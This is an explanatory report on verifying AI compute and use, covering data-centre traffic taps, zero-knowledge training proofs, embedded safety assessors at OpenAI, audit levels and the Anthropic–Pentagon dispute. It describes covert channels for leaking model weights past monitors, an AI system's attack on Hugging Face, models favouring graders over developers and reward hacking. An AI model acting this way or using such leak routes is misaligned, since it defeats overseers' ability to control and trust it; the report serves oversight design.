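If the inspected state built the whole device, it could make the device skip some packets. An inspecting state that built it could use it to smuggle out secrets along with the hashes. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem, but in a 2026 survey cited in the paper, Ilhan and colleagues concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance against a highly capable state that tampers with a chip's design or manufacture.

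The design therefore lets each side use its own components and watch what the other side's components send. Optical splitters make this possible by dividing the light in a fibre so that a copy of the signal goes down a second fibre. A splitter has no processor or software to tamper with.

The inspecting state supplies the processor that makes the hashes. A splitter gives the inspected state a copy of everything this processor sends, so that the inspected state can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The processor could still leak information through the timing of the hashes, so the inspected state supplies a component that spaces them evenly. Another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that this component has not changed the hashes.

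If either side chose the new header values, it could hide a message in them. The values also have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. The two sides therefore generate them with a coin-flip protocol. Each commits to a random number, and then both reveal their numbers. They combine the numbers by writing 0 wherever the digits agree and 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random, and the commitments stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The two sides prepare these values in bulk so that no packet has to wait for one.

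### What could still get out

The device does not rewrite the model's answers, which can carry hidden messages of their own. When two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, the data centre could pick one to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. Replay would catch most of this, but it has to tolerate small rounding differences, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could therefore leak

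200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would get out in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the cheating state controls every answer. But even at a hundredth of that rate, the model would get out in under a year, so the device could not enforce a ban on secretly training and exporting models until replay became more exact. Software that makes a model's arithmetic repeat exactly already exists. According to the paper, it should remove most of the leak if the state also has to record details such as which requests the chips processed together.

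Faked breakdowns would leak much less. A data centre of this size might have 96 hardware failures a day, and the point at which each one cuts off an answer could encode about 13 bits, for a total of about 1,250 bits a day, or 156 characters of text. Exporting a model this way would take far too long, but 156 characters could hold the names of a dozen people under surveillance.

A state could also train a model in secret and use it inside the building. Replay could rule this out if it showed that declared work had filled the chips' time, but not if many chips had been idle. The paper suggests adding taps to the internal network as well. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure no data leaves by radio or through the power lines.

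The intelligence agency's searches would be easier to check than a treaty, because there are only 10,000 a year. A device like this between the model and the analysts' screens would record a hash of every answer, even if the agency's own software failed to log the search. The FBI's unrecorded filter searches would have left hashes in such a device, because the results had to reach somebody's screen. The secure facility could match every hash to a log entry, and any hash left over would reveal an unlogged search. To get around this, the agency's engineers would have to build a hidden channel, which is much harder than neglecting to log a search.

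### What exists and what it would cost

Nobody has built the device. A simulation in Python processed about 39 megabits per second, whereas a single fibre at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. But its parts are already in commercial use. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to record the exact time of trades. According to the paper's figures, a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second, more than the 320 that a data centre with 100,000 chips would send.

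According to the paper, a demonstration should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The inspected state would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of answers a year. Storing them would take about 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million in total, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data centre. The actual amount of data should be far smaller, because the estimate includes about 200 bytes of repetitive packaging around every token. The €22.5 million does not cover the secure facility or the guards, which could cost much more than the drives.

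### Proofs about a training run

Replay at a secure facility requires the inspected state to send its data there. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that a developer could instead prove facts about a training run without handing over the data or the model's design.

The developer first commits to its training data, the model's starting weights and a private description of the procedure. Training adjusts the weights in many steps. At each step, the developer publishes hashes of selected results from each layer, while an auditor's taps hash the messages between machines. These taps make it hard to fabricate a training run. The auditor later picks a step and some random entries from that step's tables of numbers, and the developer reruns the step and proves that those entries are correct. If at least 1 percent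 of the entries in a table were wrong, 4,605 random checks would have at most about one chance in 10²⁰ of missing every error.

The proofs could also enforce a limit on computing power. Each step's proof would include a running total,

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + computation in step t,

and show that it was still below the limit. At present, regulators have to rely on the developer's own figures.

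Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. An earlier estimate of the overhead for zero-knowledge proofs of training was a factor of about 500,000. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

The word "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast, because the team has demonstrated much less than the full scheme. Most of the added overhead comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, which slowed a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight chips. The team's figure for the overhead of hashing assumes faster software than it has now. No one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of each step that works out how to change the weights, for a whole language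 model in the chips' own arithmetic. This is one of 13 open problems. The team is aiming for a proof on a model with only a million weights, and admits that failure would force a redesign. The scheme also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which are increasingly important for leading models.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect faulty chips to cause 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a training run of this size, and a cheat could disguise deliberate changes as such errors. The running total also would not reveal a second training run on machines whose connections nobody taps.

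### How ready the tools are

Two 2026 reviews by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rate how ready such tools are, using the same four grades. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April, covers 20 mechanisms built around chips and data centres. *Beyond Training* covers another 20 for models already in use.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples from April | Examples from September |
|---|---|---|---|
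| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Physical inspection of data centres | Signed records of a model's use of tools |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Remote attestation with commercial enclaves | Enclaves that attest to a model's answers |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing | Attestation that could withstand a hostile state, proofs of training | Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers |
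| Speculative | Only a concept exists | Training that starts only when several parties approve it | Monitoring the energy used by each request |

In September, 15 of the 20 mechanisms were "currently deployable", which meant only that a major provider was using the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari then assessed how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. Against a state that runs the model itself, 17 were inadequate, and the other three (enclave attestation, signed tool records and limits on the number of requests) gave only partial protection. Most of the 17 depend on an honest provider, and a state can avoid providers by using its own machines.

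These grades are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater graded seven of the September mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Some grades have also become outdated quickly. In September, "Requires R&D" meant roughly five to ten years, but Anthropic released FlashProve two months later. FlashProve is still a prototype with a large overhead, but five years now looks too long.

The April review found that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. It estimated that developing and deploying them would take six to eight years or more, partly because new chips take years to replace old ones. It also argued that a treaty does not need tamper-proof chips. A state could alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be very expensive, so inspectors mainly need to be able to detect tampering afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes this approach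 to nuclear material.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing its design

A treaty requiring states to dismantle nuclear warheads would raise a similar problem. Inspectors would need to know that an object was a real warhead, but the host could not let them learn how it was built. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposed a solution that uses neutrons.

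A source sends neutrons at the object, and detectors behind it count the ones that pass through. Different materials and thicknesses stop different numbers of neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. In the new method, each detector starts counting from a secret number instead of zero.

Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way. The host knows that a real warhead lets 300 through, so it secretly preloads the detector with 700. After the test the detector shows 700 + 300 = 1,000. The inspector would have seen the same number with no preload and no warhead, so she learns nothing about the design. A dummy that let 500 neutrons through would bring the total to 1,200. Counts vary at random, by about 30 either way for a total of 1,000, so the extra 200 would stand out.

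A dishonest host could prepare a preload of 500 for the dummy, which would also give 1,000. The inspector therefore tests a reference warhead at the same time, perhaps one that she chose from a missile in service. The host supplies two preloaded detectors and, as Glaser (2015) explained in a talk at Los Alamos, she decides at random which one to use on which object. If the preloads are 700 and 500, she has an even chance of pairing each detector with the wrong object. The totals would then be 800 for the reference warhead (500 + 300) and 1,200 for the dummy (700 + 500). The host would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 percent, of escaping detection through five rounds. A failed attempt could also reveal something about the real warhead, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

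Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method with aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. When the hidden pattern of cubes matched the reference, the counts stayed flat at about 1,200 apart from random noise. The team then tried four false patterns, three of which were obvious. The fourth replaced a single steel cube with aluminium and was harder to spot. Noise alone would have produced such a result about once in 77 tests.

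*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reported a laboratory test of another method, which can also distinguish isotopes, the different forms of one element. An extra piece of material in the beam masks the object, so inspectors learn at most the combined mass and isotopes of the two. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) described the search for an optimal protocol as unfinished after decades of research.

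### A device that might leak or lie

Older proposals used an information barrier, a computer that would measure the warhead's secrets but show only a green or red light. The host had to be sure that the computer contained no hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector had to be sure that the host had not rigged the light to always turn green. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an earlier version by Glaser, Barak and Goldston from 2012, calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. The two are hard to combine because the machine usually stays with the host before an inspection, and anyone with enough access to examine it could also alter it.

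The neutron method makes both checks easier because it never records the secret picture. The detectors in the 2016 test had no electronics. They contained droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and people could count the bubbles in a photograph. Under the protocol, the host makes a batch of detectors, and the inspector chooses some for the inspection and takes others home to test.

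The data-centre device uses optical splitters in a similar way, but it also contains processors that handle millions of packets per second. Neither side can check that traffic by eye, so each needs its own computers to check the copies. This would make the device more complicated than the warhead method, and specialists would have to try hard to break the device before two states relied on it.

No treaty appears to have used a zero-knowledge method to inspect warheads. According to the 2019 paper, past treaties limited missiles and bombers instead because there was no reliable way to verify that warheads had been dismantled. Inspectors could easily count the warheads on these, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, and negotiators had avoided checking the warheads themselves partly for fear of exposing secrets. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a cruder check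 that would confirm only that plutonium was present, that it met a minimum mass and that its isotopes were within set limits.

So the treaties that states did sign relied on large, easily counted objects. Tapping the cables of a data centre follows the same logic, since inspectors can count fibres far more easily than computations. The warhead test also can't show that the host's declaration is complete, because it can authenticate every object the host presents and still miss a warhead in an undeclared bunker.

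### Tools first or political will first

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification tools must exist before negotiations begin, or states will not have the option of a credible agreement. Glaser and colleagues made the same case for warheads in 2012, wanting their method ready for the next arms-control talks. But in 2015, APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reported little progress, "or really need for progress", since the 2014 paper. Goldston called the situation "Wait and Hurry Up", reversing an army saying.

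The treaties that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite also give their argument only partial support. States signed three of them before the tools for checking or enforcing them were complete. The IAEA's inspectors gained environmental sampling in 1997, decades after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer dates from 1987 but got a procedure for dealing with violations only in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any verification. The fourth, the Chemical Weapons Convention, lets members demand a challenge inspection, but none has ever done so.

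A lack of tools can weaken political will, however. In May 2025, when an interviewer asked US vice president JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. A reliable way to check whether China had paused would answer that doubt. It would not help with a government that wanted to stay ahead whatever its rival did, or one that refused to let foreigners near its data centres. The April review concluded that the mechanisms with the strongest verification and enforcement also meet the strongest political objections, and that better engineering alone cannot remove those objections.

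Political will therefore looks like the scarcer of the two. But it can appear suddenly, for example after a serious accident, whereas new chips take years to design and install. The case for starting now is strongest for tools that are cheap and work with existing machines. A few engineers could build and test a demonstration of the data-centre device in months, and Harack points out that companies could use verification to win customers' trust even without a treaty. Governments have less reason to delay talks until special chips or proofs of training are ready. They could begin with physical inspections, which need no new technology, and add the other tools as they mature.

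## Trusted people inside the company: OpenAI's embedded assessors and independent audits

Inspectors can read a company's secret records and question its staff without any new technology. Shareholders have long relied on auditors, who examine a company's books and give shareholders their opinion. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine some of its safety work from inside its offices, but the terms give the company considerable control over what the outsiders can see and publish.

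Outside evaluators have often received a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late to find some of the worst problems. Apollo notes that a company may use a model internally long before the public can. Much of the risk depends on how the company runs the model, such as whether its monitors cover every copy. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose so early in development that a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

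After details of the attack came out, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the access of an employee. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November, named four organisations.

### What the four organisations examine

Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to get round its developers' control, according to plans quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI provides selected models and training data, records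 of changes made during training, behaviour that its monitors have flagged, and researchers who can explain the material.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors.

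The nonprofit lab Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

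Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The main readers of Goodfire's findings are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

All four are therefore studying how OpenAI's models behave, or how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. None of the published plans covers how the company's leaders direct the models. Apollo comes closest, because it will look at internal use, but it is looking for models that work against their developers, so a model that faithfully helped an executive break the law would pass. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which models came to favour whatever would please the grader over "OpenAI leadership's stated preferences". Measuring models against those preferences can reveal disobedience,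 but someone worried about the leadership would want to examine the preferences themselves.

Apollo knows about this second worry, since its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* raised the possibility of a small group seizing power with a company's most advanced AI. The report recommends internal usage policies setting out who in a company may use its strongest systems and for what. An embedded assessor could compare such a policy with records of actual use, and some of the records Apollo needs for its claim about internal use might also help with this. The monitoring alerts probably wouldn't, because a monitor built to catch a scheming model isn't designed to flag an obedient one.

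For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four AI companies gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models and described how their staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies and to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone had released a new model. In a future round, METR could ask who gives these systems their instructions and who reviews them.

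### Permission to talk to staff

Much of an inspector's value comes from conversations with staff. In the intelligence agency example, 300 random checks had a 3 percent chance of finding one warrantless search among 10,000, but an analyst who knew about the search could lead an inspector to it. Staff can also mention a system that nobody thought to declare.

OpenAI limits these conversations. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company would therefore find out before an employee who isn't on the list could report a manager. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem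 to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true of the tools, but it doesn't address the complaint about colleagues and Slack, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

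OpenAI's treatment of its staff also affects what they will tell an assessor. In October the company fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He later called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. Whatever the reasons for the firings, employees who saw them may hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward.

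By 4 December, Apollo itself was complaining about limits on its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained which restriction had prevented a finding, and Apollo has the right to explain this publicly.

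### Who controls publication

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text, but readers could not tell whether the team had asked for changes.

The November terms are better. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Both can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

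OpenAI keeps several ways to limit what the public learns:

- It sees Transluce's report before publication and can request the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. For Apollo, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, which would leave readers to take the conclusion on trust.
- Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.
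- Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this, since employees can be mistaken and a published weakness can help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors give a company time to fix problems before publication, which is normal practice in computer security. The rule about internal models is harder to accept, because the public will learn least about the company's strongest unreleased model, which would be an obvious choice for an executive misusing AI.

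The full version of Transluce's report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after trying OpenAI's executives. This is a safeguard against an executive who wants to bury a finding. It would not help much if the board supported the misuse, because the published terms don't provide for sending the full report to a regulator or court.

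Transluce could make the redaction process easier to check by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the full text before showing the text to OpenAI. Transluce would then open the commitment for the committee, which could confirm that it had received the original version.

### Four levels of assurance

The pilots are private arrangements, each with its own terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard procedures and a common way to state how much confidence an audit deserves. The audits would cover whole companies, including their internal use of AI, their security and how they make safety decisions. Brundage leads the work at AVERI, which also ran the double-blind test of Gemini.

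The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What an auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | How well the company manages its risks as a whole, with more access to secret information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
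| AAL-3 | Similar questions, with still fewer of the company's claims taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's pilots probably fall between the first two levels. The assessors see far more than an ordinary customer does, but each looks at a narrow part of the company that OpenAI chooses.

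Only AAL-4 would satisfy an overseer who suspected the leadership of lying, because it would require an auditor to rule out hidden systems as well as check the declared ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, among other records, how a company divides up its computing power. An auditor could add up the computing power used for declared work and check what the remaining chips were doing, much as treaty inspectors would. This could expose a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips for weeks, but a few hundred improper requests to a model would use too little computing power to notice.

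Brundage and colleagues describe two ways to give auditors secret material safely. In the first, which comes from other industries, a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and everyone else has to trust them. The second uses new technology, such as an AI system that analyses material too sensitive to share and summarises it for the auditors. This resembles Rowstron's auditor in an enclave. It would let a company open its files while relying less on any one person's discretion, but AI auditors are prone to error and manipulation. The proposal calls for research and early trials to make the top two levels practical.

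### Choosing and paying the inspector

An auditor doesn't have to be dishonest for a company to benefit from choosing its own. Suppose a company's safety argument has a serious flaw, and any competent auditor has an 80 percent chance of noticing it. If a regulator picks one auditor, the flaw escapes one time in five. If the company can quietly sound out five auditors and hire one who seems satisfied, the chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is

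1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent,

assuming that their mistakes are independent. The company can then publish a sincere report from a qualified auditor.

To prevent this kind of shopping around, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and the AI industry, in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

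OpenAI's pilot includes some protections of this kind. Its protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. However, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to screen for security and confidentiality, but the power to reject individuals could also keep out a persistent critic. Transluce also hopes for deeper access in 2027, which gives it some reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

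A waiting period that stops one researcher from changing jobs would do little about an offer for the whole firm. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz mentions, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire reportedly thought it could be more valuable without the sale.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This is a practical answer to the recursive oversight problem when the principal is a company. If the principal is a government agency, the body would need protection from the government that approves its standards.

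### Inspectors and proofs compared

The parliamentary committee could place its own inspector inside the intelligence agency. The inspector could judge whether a search for "everyone who complained about the minister" had a proper purpose, which can't be established by proving that the search had a matching warrant number. If an answer seemed odd, she could ask another question or ask someone else. This method can be used now, and agencies in many countries already accept some version of it.

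But the committee would have to trust her more than it would a short checking program. The agency could mislead her with files prepared for her visit. She could grow friendly with the staff or start to think about a job there. She would also remember what she had read, and she would take longer than a machine to read 10,000 searches.

Cryptography can reduce some of these problems. If the agency publishes a Merkle root of its log every day, the inspector can check that her copy of the log matches it, so the agency can't prepare a special copy for her. She can then spend her time on what the root can't show, such as whether analysts have another way to reach the messages. A program could check every warrant number while she reads the searches that look strange.

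Outsiders may not be able to tell an inspector the agency has silenced from one who has found nothing. The committee could require the inspector to submit a statement on a fixed day each month, listing what she had asked to see and what the agency had refused. A missing statement would be a warning, like a gap in an enclave's numbered reports. This would work only if the committee appointed her and the agency could not dismiss her.

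### What the law requires

OpenAI joined the pilots voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz, it presents them as fulfilling its commitments under an accord with the White House. In Illinois, SB 315 will require annual outside audits of large developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of this kind.

An audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework covers the company's internal use of AI only as far as the framework does. California's SB 53, a similar law already in force, requires large developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. An audit against such a framework would therefore cover more than the products a company sells.

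It would still miss most misuse by the company's leaders. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model evading control, or certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. This definition would not cover an executive who used a model to find compromising material about a senator, because the executive would be supervising the model closely and nobody would be physically hurt.

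A legislature that wanted auditors to look for such conduct would have to write that into the law. It could require companies to record who instructs their most capable internal models, and to let auditors sample those records and speak to any employee in private. Auditors would also need a way to report findings about the chief executive to someone outside the company.

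## Military use of Claude: would a government accept verification?

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to hold the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to two limits on its use of Claude, but had no way to check whether the department complied. The dispute that followed shows how a powerful government reacts when a supplier tries to restrict it, and why nobody outside the government could later say what Claude had done in a war.

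### "All lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, which neither side disputes.

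In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argues that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could buy phone location records from data brokers and have a model turn them into a diary of each person's movements. A promise of lawful use would not prevent this if it is legal.

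On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The label would treat Anthropic as a threat to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the department six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

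A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had become hostile in the press, wanted an approval role in operations, and had questioned the use of Claude in one of them. News reports linked that episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. But Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and the court found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a meeting where Anthropic said the department would have to call it in real time to request an exception, a requirement that a commander could reasonably object to.

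Two courts have since ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August the California court set aside one designation and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation on 25 September. The second case concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Henderson dissented, warning that any replacement supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

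On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings before. The petition appears to be still pending in early December, and the second designation remains in force.

### What each company could check

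Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model after delivering it. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores either. This lack of access helped Anthropic in the California court, because it meant the company could hardly sabotage an operation. It also meant that Anthropic would not know about a violation unless somebody told it.

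OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes much more technical control.

| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's terms, as OpenAI describes them |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Most national security work, but no mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with extra wording on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons |
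| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic does not control | Only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety software |
| Automated checks | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and can update |
| The company's staff | Respond to the department's feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help run the system |

OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the company's limits. OpenAI should be able to detect some violations that Anthropic could not. But the announcement does not explain what happens to a request that a classifier flags, or whether OpenAI's cleared staff could report it to Congress. The only remedy it mentions is ending the contract.

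The wording also limits what OpenAI can check. The contract bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. A classifier can recognise a request about an American, but it would have difficulty establishing why an analyst made it. The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it, although the published weapons clause gives a date for only one directive.

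Michael's fear that a supplier might alter a model applies at least as much to OpenAI, which can update its classifiers while the department is using them. The department accepted that ability in OpenAI's case, so technical control was probably not its main objection to Anthropic. The appeals court also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

The department also had a claim to verify. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Rao calling AI "a fundamental black box" and reports Judge Katsas's worry that it might not work as the government wants. If Anthropic published a cryptographic commitment to Claude's weights, and the department's computers attested to running the same weights, the department would know that nobody had replaced the model it tested, but not how that model would behave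 in a new situation.

### The Minab question

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. The department was still using Claude in its targeting platform. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that US forces used the platform to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. In June Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the school strike. He added that this use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

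If a congressional committee wanted a verified answer but didn't need to learn about other targets or the intelligence behind them, it would have to replace the question of Claude's "role" with narrower ones. Did Claude mention the site before the strike? Did it propose the site as a target? Did an officer then approve it? To answer these questions, the department would have needed four things in place by 27 February.

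1. A recorder between the targeting platform and Claude saves every request and answer, with the time and the coordinates of every place mentioned. It releases an answer only after saving it.

2. The platform gives each proposed target a number that stays with it until the strike, and the officer who approves the target signs the record with a personal key. Without the number, a suggestion from Claude could pass through several other programs and lose any trace of its origin.

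3. Every hour, the recorder sends a Merkle root of its log to an office outside the department, such as a court's secure registry. It does this even when nothing has happened, so that the timing does not give away a coming attack.

4. The department and the committee agree on a program to check the log, and on the questions it may answer.

After the strike, the committee enters the coordinates of the school, which are public. The program looks for any place within, say, 200 metres that appears in the log before the missile hit. If Claude had mentioned a point 120 metres east and 90 metres north of the school, the program would compute

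120² + 90² = 22,500,

which is less than 200² = 40,000, so the entry would count. A condition this exact suits a zero-knowledge proof. Coordinates are also safer than words, because an old database might list the building as a barracks, and a search for "school" would then find nothing.

The program could return one of four results: Claude never mentioned the site, Claude mentioned it without proposing it, Claude proposed it and an officer approved, or Claude proposed it and the log contains no approval. Each result reveals at most two bits of information. The program should accept only places that US forces have already hit, because otherwise someone with access could try locations until they found the next target.

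The cloud company or contractor that hosts the platform would operate the recorder, and the court would keep the roots. Cleared staff from the department's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would run the checking program. These staff would need joint custody of the machine because the department might want to tamper with the result. Anthropic would only supply the commitment to Claude's weights, so that the model could be identified in the log.

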